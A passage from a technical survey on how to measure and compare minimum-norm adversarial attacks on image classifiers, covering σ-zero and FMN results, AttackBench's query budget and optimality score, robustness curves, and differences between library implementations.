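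Cinà and colleagues did not include JSMA or the CW L0 attack in their comparison. The tested attacks most closely related to CW and DeepFool were EAD and SparseFool, which both work mainly by reducing L1. They also ran VFGA, PDPGD, FMN and two versions of the Brendel & Bethge attack (BB). The second version, BBadv, starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class.

The table gives the median L0 distance, then the mean time per image, for five networks. Both MNIST networks had adversarial training, one with DDN and the other with TRADES. The figures for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-28-10 with 94.78% accuracy, come from the preprint of *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024).

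| Attack | MNIST, DDN training | MNIST, TRADES | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L∞ training | CIFAR-10, L1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 469 (1.07 s) | 463 (2.87 s) | 3,072 (1.42 s) | 3,072 (11.31 s) | 3,072 (1.63 s) |
| EAD | 49 (0.47 s) | 48 (0.50 s) | 126 (2.32 s) | 90 (1.92 s) | 800 (0.94 s) |
| PDPGD | 38 (0.23 s) | 42 (0.23 s) | 27 (0.64 s) | 63 (0.64 s) | 75 (0.41 s) |
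| VFGA | 27 (0.05 s) | 57 (0.05 s) | 11 (0.17 s) | 24 (0.59 s) | 51 (0.32 s) |
| FMN | 29 (0.21 s) | 24 (0.22 s) | 7 (0.60 s) | 26 (0.59 s) | 52 (0.24 s) |
| BB | 18 (0.90 s) | 18 (0.74 s) | 7 (5.81 s) | ∞ (0.63 s) | ∞ (1.04 s) |
| BBadv | 19 (0.77 s) | 89 (0.71 s) | 7 (4.57 s) | 16 (4.68 s) | 34 (5.28 s) |
| σ-zero | 16 (0.31 s) | 9 (0.31 s) | 5 (0.74 s) | 11 (0.73 s) | 32 (0.43 s) |

σ-zero succeeded on every image and had the lowest median on all five networks. Most of its rivals also succeeded on more than 99% of images. SparseFool's success rate ranged from 56% to 97%. BB succeeded on only 15% of images on the L∞-trained network and 28% on the L1-trained one, because it often failed to find a starting point.

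With the same 2,000 queries, σ-zero's median number of changed values was about half of FMN's on average across ten CIFAR-10 networks. Its lead over BBadv was much smaller on the L1-trained network, with a median of 32 changed values against 34.

σ-zero finds closer examples than the fastest attacks but takes longer, although the paper's abstract also claims that it beats every competing sparse attack on efficiency. On these networks, σ-zero was 2 to 12 times faster than BBadv but took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as FMN. VFGA was faster than σ-zero on all five networks and faster than FMN on three. VFGA used only 320 to 1,330 queries per image, but on CIFAR-10 it needed far more memory than σ-zero (11.7 GB against 1.5 GB on the L∞-trained network).

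SparseFool's results are suspiciously poor. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 57% of images, with a median of 3,072 changed values. In Césaire and colleagues' test on an ordinary ResNet18, it succeeded on more than 99% of images, with a median of 9 changed values. The difference between the networks is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the code or its settings probably caused the poor results.

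Counting misclassified images as having distance zero also lowers the medians on less accurate networks. On another L1-trained network, σ-zero's median was 20. That network seems to have misclassified about 24% of the test images before the attack, and only 55.4% of all test images had a distance of 24 or less, so the median among correctly classified images must be above 24. Counting the misclassified images as zero makes comparisons between networks unreliable, but it doesn't change the ranking of attacks on that network.

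### The runs with 100 steps

The preprint also includes 100-step runs, in which σ-zero used 200 queries per image. σ-zero still succeeded on every image, but it no longer always had the lowest median. The table gives medians, with success rates in brackets if below 100%.

| Attack | MNIST, DDN training | MNIST, TRADES | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L∞ training | CIFAR-10, L1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
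| PDPGD | 359 | 254 (95.0%) | 3,057 | 2,421 (99.4%) | 2,566 (99.5%) |
| FMN | 30 (88.9%) | ∞ (14.8%) | 8 (98.9%) | 27 (80.7%) | ∞ (43.9%) |
| BBadv | 21 | 34 | 10 | 18 | 37 |
| σ-zero | 22 | 13 | 9 | 16 | 43 |

Of the preprint's ten CIFAR-10 networks, BBadv had the lower median on five, σ-zero had the lower median on four, and they tied on one. The two attacks used almost the same number of queries, but σ-zero was much faster on most networks. On the L1-trained network, for example, it took 0.04 seconds per image, while BBadv took 0.40.

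FMN had the lowest median perturbation on the ordinary network but failed on many images on other networks. A small number of steps that is enough for FMN on one network can therefore be far too few on another. By contrast, in its L1 results, going from 100 to 500 steps made little difference.

BBadv did worse with more steps on the TRADES network, where its median rose from 34 at 100 steps to 89 at 1,000. Extra steps shouldn't lose a closer example already found, so the two runs probably followed different paths, perhaps because they started from different images. The 1,000-step result may understate how well BBadv can do on that network.

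In a separate test on the MNIST network with DDN training, Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero improved with more than 1,000 steps. Its success rate when changing at most 24 pixels rose from 83.7% with 1,000 steps to 88.6% with 5,000.

### σ-zero against fixed-budget attacks

In that separate test, σ-zero stopped as soon as it found an adversarial example within the budget. This let Cinà and colleagues compare it with fixed-budget attacks, including Sparse-PGD, which uses gradients, and Sparse-RS, which makes random changes and uses only forward passes. They gave Sparse-RS twice as many steps because it uses no backward passes.

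σ-zero reportedly won in 17 of 18 configurations. But when attacks could change at most 24 values, another attack had a higher success rate on five of the 12 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Those gaps were all below one percentage point, while σ-zero's largest lead was about 11 points. More steps helped Sparse-RS on the L∞-trained network, where it succeeded on 82.9% of images with 10,000 steps, compared with 80.9% for σ-zero with 5,000.

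### When the default settings fail

Cinà and colleagues say that σ-zero needs no time-consuming tuning. They varied σ from 0.0000001 to 0.1 and the starting threshold from 0 to 0.5 on one L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, and the median stayed between 12 and 14.

Two networks trained specifically against L0 attacks gave a very different result. The ICLR paper's appendix reports these medians at 1,000 steps:

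| Attack | First L0-trained network | Second L0-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| BBadv | 183 | 290 |
| σ-zero, default settings | 144 | 187 |
| FMN | 32 | 26 |
| σ-zero, σ = 1 and starting threshold 0.1 | 27 | 22 |

With its default settings, σ-zero needed more than four times as many changes as FMN on the first network and seven times as many on the second. With two settings adjusted, it needed fewer changes than FMN on both. The value of σ that worked was ten times the largest value in the earlier tuning test.

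Someone who relied on σ-zero's default settings would have overestimated the median distance by a factor of five on one network and more than eight on the other. They could not have detected the error from the success rate, which was 100% with both groups of settings. Running FMN as well would have exposed it.

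## Scoring perturbation distance across images and datasets

With the wrong settings, σ-zero succeeded on every image, but its distances were several times too large. A mean distance can also be misleadingly low, because papers often average only the images on which an attack succeeded. An attack that fails on the hardest images therefore gets a lower mean.

Suppose attacks A and B run on the same five images. Both find adversarial examples at distance 1 on the first four. On the fifth, A fails and B finds one at distance 6.

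| Attack | Distances | Mean of successes | Median, failures counted as infinite | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, failed | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

A's mean is half of B's, even though B does at least as well on every image. The medians are equal because the fifth image doesn't affect the middle value. B has the higher success rate, but that rate doesn't depend on distance, so B would still have scored 100% if all five distances had been 6.

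CW's results on one of Croce and Hein's MNIST networks, which had L∞ adversarial training, show the same problem. The mean L2 distances, 1.76 for CW and 1.12 for FAB, understate how much worse CW did. With changes of up to 3.0, CW left the network with 46.8% accuracy, while FAB with ten restarts reduced it to zero. If CW had fooled the network on all the remaining images, its mean would have been at least 2.1. Assuming the mean and the accuracies cover the same images, CW must have found no adversarial change of any size for more than a quarter of the test images.

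Averaging distances over only the successful attacks is harmless when every attack always succeeds. *PDPGD* (2021) reports such averages and omits the success rates because they were 100% in all cases but one. The exception was DeepFool on an MNIST network with L∞ adversarial training, where its average is hard to interpret without the success rate.

### What the median hides

A median that counts failures as infinite, as in the σ-zero tests, gives no usable distance when an attack fools fewer than half the images. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ALMA, reports no median in those cases. For example, it gives none for CW's L2 attack on CROWN-IBP, an MNIST network trained for provable robustness in L∞, because the attack succeeded on only 2.6% of images.

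The median becomes unstable when the success rate is close to 50%. With 100 steps, the L1 version of FMN succeeded on 50.3% of images on an MNIST network trained with TRADES, and its median distance was 42.02. That is close to the largest distance it found on any image, because failures made up nearly all of the half above the median. With 1,000 steps, it succeeded on 98.3% of images and its median fell to 8.28.

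A lower median doesn't always mean a better attack, because it only shows that the attack can fool half the images with smaller changes. On CROWN-IBP, FMN had a median L1 distance of 3.50 with 1,000 steps, and ALMA had 5.65. But FMN found no adversarial example for nearly 12% of images, while ALMA found one for every image.

The success rate at unlimited distance is useful mainly as a check. With no limit, an attack could replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 1, so an adversarial example nearly always exists. Cinà and colleagues point out in *AttackBench* that success at large distances helps show whether an attack is failing because of faulty code or because it doesn't suit the network.

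### The robustness curve

A robustness curve avoids choosing a single distance or a single percentile. For each permitted distance ε, it gives the share of images that the network still classifies correctly:

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε,

where d(x) is the distance the attack found for image x. Images that the network already misclassifies have d(x) = 0, and failures have an infinite distance. The curve therefore starts at the network's clean accuracy, its accuracy without any attack.

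The curves for A and B both stay at 100% until distance 1, where they drop to 20%. B's curve reaches zero at distance 6, while A's stays at 20% at all larger distances. So B is never worse than A, and is better only from distance 6 onwards.

The curve gives all the other statistics. The median is the distance where the curve falls to 50%, and the success rate at ε is 1 − ρ(ε). The area under the curve is the mean distance, counting images the model already misclassifies as zero. B's area is 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, the same as its mean. A's area is infinite because A fails on the fifth image.

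Each distance is only an upper bound, so the network's true curve lies on or below the measured one. A stronger attack gives a lower measured curve.

The range of distances on a curve should suit the network. Croce and Hein chose five distances for each network so that accuracy would fall from near its clean value to near zero. In L2, these ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 for their ordinary MNIST network and from 0.1 to 0.4 for their ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At a distance of 0.5, the MNIST network would still classify almost every image correctly, while the CIFAR-10 network would misclassify most images.

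### The optimality score

The optimality score reduces a curve to one number by comparing it with the attack frontier, the smallest distance that any attack in a pool found for each image. Scionis and colleagues write it as

score = (ρ(0) · ε_min − area of the attack) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area of the frontier).

Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, and ε_min is the smallest distance at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. Both areas run from 0 to ε_min. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε_min scores 0.

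Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, the frontier distances are 1, 2 and 3, and the attack's distances are 1, 3 and 4:

1. The frontier reaches zero at 3, so ε_min = 3.
2. The clean accuracy is 1, so ρ(0) · ε_min = 3.
3. The frontier's area is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.
4. The attack's area stops at 3, so its distance of 4 counts as 3. The area is the mean of 1, 3 and 3, which is 7/3.
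5. The score is (3 − 7/3) / (3 − 2) = 2/3.

Using the clean accuracy keeps misclassified images from raising the score. If we add a fourth image that the network already gets wrong, ρ(0) falls to 0.75, the two areas fall to 1.75 and 1.5, and the score is still 2/3. With 1 in place of the clean accuracy, the score would rise to 5/6, although the attack performed no better.

Cinà and colleagues, who introduced the score, also write that it uses clean accuracy, but their printed formula has the accuracy at ε_min instead. The frontier's accuracy at ε_min is zero by definition, and putting zero into the formula would give the attack in the example a score of 7/6. That is above the supposed maximum of 1, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

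Because of the cut-off at ε_min, an attack can fail on the hardest image without lowering its score. If the pool contains only attacks A and B, the frontier distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and ε_min is 6. A's failure on the hardest image then counts as a distance of 6, the same as B's success, and both attacks score 1. The score should therefore be reported with the attack's success rate.

Two attacks with the same score can also differ on every image. In the three-image example, an attack with distances of 2, 2 and 3 would also score 2/3. It is worse than the first attack on the first image and better on the other two, so their curves cross. On each of the three images, one of the two attacks reaches the frontier.

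### How the pool changes the score

The score compares an attack's perturbation distance with the smallest distance found by any attack in the pool, which may be well above the true minimum. If every attack in the pool misses the same nearby adversarial example, the score won't reveal it, and only a proved minimum from an exact solver could.

An attack's score can change when another attack is added to the pool, even though its own adversarial examples stay the same. The table holds one attack's distances at 1, 3 and 4 and changes only the frontier.

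| Frontier distances | ε_min | Attack's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, a new attack has found a closer example for the second image, and the score falls as expected. In the third row, a new attack has found one for the third image, and the score rises to 1 because ε_min falls to 2 and distance beyond that no longer counts against the first attack.

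One very robust image can have the opposite effect on ε_min. If the frontier distances are 1, 2 and 30, and the attack's are 1, 3 and 31, the attack's distances are still too large by 1 on two images, but its score is now 56/57, or about 0.98. An attack can therefore score close to 1 despite large relative errors on fragile images.

Scores from two papers are comparable only if they use the same pool, images, networks and query limit. When someone submits a new attack, AttackBench updates the frontier and recalculates every attack's score. Scionis and colleagues fix and release their reference pool for a similar reason. If every attack in the pool fails on an image, the frontier never reaches zero, and the tester must choose and report an upper limit.

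### Units and rounding

We can compare two distances only if we know how they were measured. For L0 on colour images, researchers should report both the number of changed pixels and the number of changed colour values, because either count alone can favour one attack, as in the 2018 comparison.

L1, L2 and L∞ distances depend on the input scale, but L0 does not. An L∞ distance of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and about 0.063 on a scale from −1 to 1. L1 and L2 distances grow by the same factors. Some networks also divide each colour channel by its own constant before processing the image. If the constants differ, no single factor converts the distances back, so it is better to measure them on the original pixels.

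Some papers also normalise the distance. Szegedy and colleagues' figures are easy to convert back to L2 distances, but the DeepFool paper's relative distances aren't, because they are averaged over images with different L2 norms.

Rounding to 8-bit values matters much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. If an attack changes a value by less than half a level, about 0.002, rounding restores the original. In Rony and colleagues' tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the best attacks had a median L2 distance of 0.09. A change of that size spread evenly over all 3,072 values would alter each by about 0.0016, and rounding would erase it all. Real attacks change some values more than others, so part of the change would survive, but the network might classify the image correctly again. The best median on an ordinary MNIST network was 1.31, which would change each pixel by about 0.047, or 12 levels,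 if spread evenly.

L∞ distances show the same difference. FAB's mean was 0.066 (about 17 levels) on Croce and Hein's ordinary MNIST network and 0.006 (about one and a half levels) on their CIFAR-10 network. Pixels in a stored image can only change by whole levels, so a largest change of one and a half levels has to become one or two. Testers should round the image, check that the network still misclassifies it, and then measure the distance.

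Searching for the smallest ε at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds adds error to the measured distance. Rony and colleagues searched for APGD's L2 distance to a precision of 0.01, which is less than 1% of the median distance on their ordinary MNIST network but about 11% of the median on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

### Which images, labels and results count

Giving already misclassified images a distance of zero shrinks the mean in proportion to the clean accuracy, as in Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 results. The median shifts too. One of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks had 79.4% accuracy after L∞ adversarial training. If the other 20.6% of images counted as zero, the median would be the distance below which only about 37% of the correctly classified images fall. On their MNIST networks, with at least 98.5% accuracy, the shift would be tiny. (Croce and Hein avoid this by leaving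 misclassified images out of their means.)

Papers also differ on what counts as success for a targeted attack. Carlini and Wagner require the attack to reach the chosen class, while Scionis and colleagues accept any wrong class, which can only give equal or smaller distances for the same search. Croce and Hein also accept any wrong class in their targeted version of FAB. In their later tests, the targeted version was almost always stronger than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10 but almost always weaker on MNIST, so the better choice can depend on the dataset.

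Untargeted attacks can also reach different classes from the same image. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced FMN, shows a CIFAR-10 image of a ship that most attacks turned into an "airplane", while FMN reached "dog" at a much smaller distance. This is a fair win for FMN because any wrong label was allowed. In a targeted test, all attacks would need the same target for each image.

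Finally, an attack may return the last image it tried or the best one it found. Many minimum-norm attacks move back and forth across the class boundary, so the network may classify the last image correctly. In the DDN example above, the attack found an adversarial example at distance 1.000 in the first step and lost it in the second. If the program stopped there and returned the last image, it would report a failure. AttackBench avoids this by tracking the images that an attack sends to the network and keeping the closest misclassified one. This measures what the search found, which may differ from what the program returns to a user. A large difference between the two suggests a problem in the code.

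### Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 distances don't belong in one average

Distances on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ greatly in scale, even in the same units. The table gives FAB's mean distances on Croce and Hein's ordinary networks.

| Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST divided by CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 6.04 | 2.87 | 2.1 |
| L2 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| L∞ | 0.066 | 0.006 | 11 |

The ratio between MNIST and CIFAR-10 distances changes with the distance measure, so no single factor converts results from one dataset to the other. Fixed distance limits also differ between the datasets. *$L_p$-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) counts an untargeted L∞ attack as successful within 0.3 on MNIST and within 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

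The measured distances are smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though a CIFAR-10 image has 3.9 times as many values. Changing every value by the same amount would give an L1 distance 3.9 times as large on CIFAR-10 and an L2 distance about twice as large. Other differences must therefore outweigh the effect of size.

The background is probably one reason perturbation distances differ between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most MNIST pixels are completely black, so an attack can only brighten them, while it can raise or lower most CIFAR-10 values. MNIST digits also have strong contrast, and a network can learn to ignore faint grey marks without losing the shape of the digit. CIFAR-10 photographs have many intermediate shades and colours, which a network can't ignore so easily.

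The networks attacked on each dataset also differ. Croce and Hein's ordinary networks had 98.7% accuracy on MNIST and 89.2% on CIFAR-10, and a less accurate network probably has more images close to a class boundary. Training can affect the distance as much as the dataset does. In Rony and colleagues' tests, ALMA's median L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.09 for an ordinary network, 0.67 for one with L∞ adversarial training and 0.92 for one with L2 adversarial training. The 0.92 is closer to ALMA's median of 1.32 on an ordinary MNIST network than to 0.09.

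The dataset with the larger distances dominates an average taken across datasets. Suppose one attack has mean distances of 1.00 on MNIST and 0.42 on CIFAR-10, and another has 1.25 and 0.21. The first has the lower combined mean, 0.71 against 0.73, but its CIFAR-10 distance is twice the second attack's, while its MNIST distance is only 20% smaller.

Averaging accuracies instead of distances avoids mixing units, but one network can still dominate the result. Croce and Hein pooled L2 results from three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks at five distances each. On average, CW left accuracy 9.65 percentage points higher than the best attack did. When they removed the MNIST network with L∞ adversarial training, which accounted for nearly 90% of the total gap, the average fell to 1.44 points. Removing it also moved projected gradient descent from slightly ahead of CW (9.51 points) to clearly behind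 it (3.54 points).

A geometric mean handles differences in scale better, because halving the distance on any one network changes the mean by the same factor. Rony and colleagues use it to summarise their results separately for each dataset. The mean can still hide large differences between networks, as their median L2 distances on MNIST show. Both attacks ran for 1,000 steps.

| MNIST network | DDN | ALMA |
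|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| DDN training | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| TRADES | 1.91 | 1.55 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| Geometric mean | 1.61 | 1.61 |

ALMA found closer adversarial examples than DDN on three networks. On the fourth, DDN's median distance was 23% lower than ALMA's, and DDN failed on 0.7% of images. The summary makes the two attacks look equally good. It also lists CW's success rate on MNIST as about 40%, because it takes the geometric mean across four networks. CW's actual rate was nearly 100% on three of them and 2.6% on CROWN-IBP.

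The optimality score has no units, so averaging it across networks is more reasonable. Cinà and colleagues developed it partly because the areas under the curves aren't directly comparable between networks with different clean accuracies. But an average can hide a bad result on one network, so each network needs its own score.

### Paired comparisons

A comparison of two attacks is fairest when both are run on the same images and the same network, and their distances are compared image by image. Some images are much easier to attack than others, and pairing the distances by image removes that variation.

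Suppose two attacks run on the same 1,000 images, and the second attack's distances are 0.03 larger on average. The distances have a standard deviation of 0.5 across images, but the difference between the two attacks on the same image has a standard deviation of only 0.05.

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the two sets of distances as independent | 0.03 | −0.014 to 0.074 |
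| Pairing the distances by image | 0.03 | 0.027 to 0.033 |

The first interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. The second interval, calculated from the same data, excludes zero. Readers can calculate only the first from published means and standard deviations, so papers need to release the distance for each image.

AttackBench identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so researchers can match results for the same image even if two attacks process the images in different orders or in different laboratories. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, which would expose a modified copy of the dataset.

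When an attack fails on an image, its distance is infinite, so we can't subtract it from the other attack's distance. One solution is to count how often each attack finds the closer adversarial example, with a failure counting as a loss if the other attack succeeds. If one attack wins on 300 of 1,000 images, the other wins on 240, and they tie on 460, the first leads by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5. Distances within a small tolerance, such as half a brightness level in L∞, should count as ties so that meaningless differences don't count as wins.

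A count of wins ignores how large each win is, so it should be reported with the curves and medians. Testers can bootstrap an interval for statistics like these. They draw 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping both attacks' distances for each image together, then recalculate the difference between the attacks. They repeat both steps a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

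These intervals also help in interpreting small differences in accuracy. On 1,000 images, a gap of 0.1 percentage points is one image. Scionis and colleagues report that, across 13 networks at the standard limits, AutoAttack left L∞ accuracy an average of 0.2 points lower than their largest ensemble of attacks did, or about two images per network.

An interval of this kind accounts only for variation from the choice of images. Even with more images, it doesn't show what would happen on another network. Measuring the variation from the attack's randomness requires repeated runs with different random starts. A comparison should therefore report results separately for each dataset and network, and give the number of networks on which each attack did better.

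The comparison should include adversarially trained networks, because the attacks may score nearly the same on ordinary ones. At an L2 distance of 1.5, Croce and Hein's ordinary MNIST network kept 8.8% accuracy against CW and 7.0% against FAB with 100 restarts. Their MNIST network with L∞ adversarial training kept 77.6% against CW and 12.2% against FAB. Similarly, on Rony and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every L2 attack had a median distance between 0.09 and 0.12. On CROWN-IBP, the medians ranged from 0.97 to 5.19, and CW failed too often to have one.

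## Measuring runtime and comparing implementations

An attack that runs longer usually finds adversarial examples closer to the original image, so we can only compare distances if we know how much computation each attack used. Researchers measure computation in seconds, steps or queries, and the choice can change which attack looks fastest.

Runtime in seconds measures how long a user waits, but it depends on the processor, the program and the number of images processed together, so times from two papers are rarely comparable. The number of steps doesn't depend on the hardware, but one attack's step can take far more work than another's. Five restarts multiply the work by up to five, and CW repeats its search for each value of c. For these reasons, *AttackBench* argues that giving every attack the same number of steps doesn't make a comparison fair. A step count is more useful for showing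 whether one attack would improve with more steps.

Query counts are better for comparing algorithms because they include the extra passes and don't depend on the hardware. But they leave out memory use and any computation outside the network, such as JSMA's scoring of pixel pairs.

The query count also depends on how an attack is implemented. Many attacks need the gradient of the difference between two logits, f_k − f_y. A program can subtract the logits and compute one gradient, or compute both gradients and subtract them. The results are the same, but the second method takes two backward passes instead of one. Counting the forward pass, 2,000 queries allow 1,000 steps with the first method and only 666 with the second. Cinà and colleagues found the slower method in code for both CW and FAB.

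Early stopping makes runtime depend on the network too. An attack that stops at its first adversarial example finishes sooner on a fragile network than on a robust one.

### How AttackBench limits the cost

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' code. They limited each implementation to 2,000 queries per image. They ran untargeted attacks against five networks using the full CIFAR-10 test set and against four using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, but did not use MNIST.

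AttackBench enforces the limit without changing the attacks' code. It wraps the network in a program that counts the passes for each image. After 2,000 queries on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make any more progress.

AttackBench runs each fixed-budget attack at ten values of ε and divides the queries among the runs. For L1 attacks, it starts at ε = 10, halves ε after a success and doubles it after a failure. Once it has one value that works and one that doesn't, it repeatedly tries the midpoint. If the closest example the attack can find is at distance 2, the search tries 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, then uses the other six runs to narrow ε to within about 0.02.

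The extended version of the paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but the numbers it lists add up to only 650, with 510 from testing 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and 140 from testing 35 on four ImageNet networks. The other 165 are probably a second run of the L∞ tests, because rerunning the 33 L∞ implementations on the five CIFAR-10 networks would add exactly 165 experiments, and the appendix includes L∞ results from a run with one image per batch instead of 128. The abstract of the published 2025 version also gives a total of over 800.

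### Why queries and seconds can disagree

The table shows some of the results for AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-28-10. The last column gives the optimality score as a percentage, so 100 is the best possible.

| Attack and code | Distance | Queries | Seconds | Seconds per query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | L2 | 2,000 | 262 | 0.13 | 98.0 |
| FAB, AdvLib | L2 | 1,981 | 270 | 0.14 | 96.9 |
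| APGD, AdvLib | L2 | 1,990 | 263 | 0.13 | 96.8 |
| APGD, original | L2 | 1,896 | 397 | 0.21 | 97.9 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | L2 | 161 | 21 | 0.13 | 67.2 |
| DeepFool, original | L2 | 28 | 33 | 1.18 | 67.2 |
| CW, AdvLib | L∞ | 1,514 | 207 | 0.14 | 61.0 |
| CW, ART | L∞ | 1,997 | 2,270 | 1.14 | 42.3 |

A query took 0.13 or 0.14 seconds in five of the eight rows, so the number of queries predicts the running time well. Counting forward and backward passes equally also seems reasonable, because FAB and DDN took nearly the same time per query even though FAB made more than four backward passes for every forward pass and DDN made equal numbers of each.

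The original version of DeepFool reached the same score as Foolbox's version with about a sixth as many queries, but it took 55% longer. It probably attacks images one at a time, while Foolbox's version processes a whole batch and continues until the last image is finished.

ART's version of CW took 11 times as long as AdvLib's and got a lower score. Some of that time may have passed after the search had effectively ended, because AttackBench lets an attack's program keep running after it has used its 2,000 queries.

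These times probably each cover one batch of 128 images, though Cinà and colleagues don't state the number. Projected gradient descent (PGD) in L∞ took 282 seconds in the main tests and 10 seconds in the run with one image per batch. Attacking the whole test set one image at a time could not be 28 times faster than attacking it in batches, so both times must be for a single batch. If they are also for the same network, batching cut the time per image from 10 seconds to about 2.2.

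Batching helps some programs more than others. In the main L∞ tests, Foolbox's version of the iterative gradient sign method took 692 seconds, while PDPGD took 285. With one image per batch, the iterative method was faster, at 10.2 seconds against 12.4. The iterative method uses a fixed budget, ε, so searching for the smallest adversarial change requires a different ε for each image. Only AdvLib allows different ε values within a batch, so the other libraries probably have to split their batches.

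### DDN, DeepFool and CW in L2

DDN and APGD tied for the highest average L2 score on the five CIFAR-10 networks, at 92.9. DDN took 278 seconds. Foolbox's DeepFool took 21.2 seconds and scored 40.6.

DeepFool was 13 times faster than DDN, although DDN used only about four times as many queries (1,996 against 511). The ratios differ because the times come from the slowest network for each attack, while the query counts are averages over all five networks. DeepFool used 1,995 queries on one network trained for provable robustness and fewer than 200 on each of the others. On the ordinary network, DDN used 12.4 times as many queries as DeepFool and took 12.4 times as long.

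TrustRegion is an attack that limits each step to a region where its approximation of the network should hold. On the ordinary network, one version of it beat DeepFool on queries, time and score, with 81 queries, 11 seconds and a score of 87.6. But on a network adversarially trained with extra data, that version succeeded on only about a third of the images that the network had classified correctly, while DeepFool succeeded on all of them with a score of 50.

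The CW results vary greatly between libraries. For each attack, the table gives the lowest success rate across the networks, which includes images that the network misclassified without an attack.

| L2 attack | Score, ordinary network | Queries, ordinary network | Average score, five networks | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, AdvLib | 96.0 | 1,998 | 81.8 | 88.1% |
| CW, Foolbox | 95.8 | 1,560 | 78.6 | 99.3% |
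| CW, CleverHans | 95.5 | 2,000 | 78.3 | 59.8% |
| CW, ART | 84.8 | 1,999 | 69.4 | 36.9% |
| CW, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 402 | 64.8 | 51.4% |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 2,000 | 92.9 | 100% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 161 | 40.6 | 92.8% |

On the ordinary network, the best and worst versions of CW differed by 30.7 points, almost as much as DDN and DeepFool did (30.8 points). Researchers could conclude that CW is no better than DeepFool if they used TorchAttacks' version, or that it is nearly as good as DDN if they used AdvLib's.

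All of these scores are for a shortened CW attack, and the full attack might well come closer to DDN. Most CW programs default to 10,000 steps for each value of c, so Cinà and colleagues reduced the search to fit within 2,000 queries. Carlini's code allows up to 180,000 queries, 90 times as many. If the shortened search tried nine values of c, each would get only about 111 steps, but the paper doesn't give the number of values used.

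Cinà and colleagues left most other settings at each program's defaults. This is a good test of what a user gets from a library without tuning, but it doesn't show whether a poor result comes from the algorithm or its settings.

AttackBench lists 22 attacks but compares only 20. It gives no results for JSMA or SparseFool and doesn't explain why. The six L0 implementations it tested were σ-zero, two versions of FMN, VFGA, PDPGD and an L0 version of PGD. It didn't test CW's L0 attack either.

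### Scores that can't be right

Some of AttackBench's scores for failed attacks contradict its definition of the score, which gives 0 to an attack that finds nothing. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never searched for an adversarial example. Its success rate on the ordinary network was 5.2%, which is the share of images that the network already misclassified. Yet its L2 score is 66.2, almost the same as DeepFool's.

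The problem is even clearer on a network whose defence makes its gradients misleading. The original version of FAB had a 93.6% success rate there and an L2 score of 1.4. TorchAttacks' version had a 34.6% success rate, barely above the 34.5% of images already misclassified, and an L2 score of 50. The program that calculates the scores may handle infinite distances incorrectly.

The CW scores for ART and TorchAttacks are probably too high, because both versions failed on many images. This problem shouldn't affect DDN or Foolbox's CW, which succeeded on nearly every image.

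### The same attack in different libraries

Implementations of the same attack can score very differently. On CIFAR-10, the original code for L1 APGD had an average score of 90.9, while ART's version scored 25.6.

Cinà and colleagues trace the difference to the number of random starts, which is one in the original and five in ART. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they use up queries that the search over ε needs. If each of the ten runs has 200 queries, five full starts use 1,000 at a single ε. The search then reaches the query limit after ε = 10 and ε = 5, before trying anything smaller.

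The restarts probably don't explain the whole difference, because ART uses the same setting in L2. Its L2 score on the ordinary network was 95.8, close to the original's 97.9. In L1, ART scored 12 on that network and the original scored 96. The original code includes a version of APGD designed for L1, which ART's implementation may lack.

Even an attack's original code can perform poorly with its default settings. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2 in L2 and 39.1 in L∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9 and 97. The original used cross-entropy by default, whereas AdvLib used a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits.

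A library can also be reliable for one distance and poor for another. Foolbox's FMN matched the original in L1 and L∞, but its average L2 score was 54, compared with 89 for the original. AdvLib has many of the best implementations, but its PGD averaged 55 in L2, compared with 83 for TorchAttacks' PGD. Users therefore have to check the particular attack and distance rather than rely on a library's general reputation.

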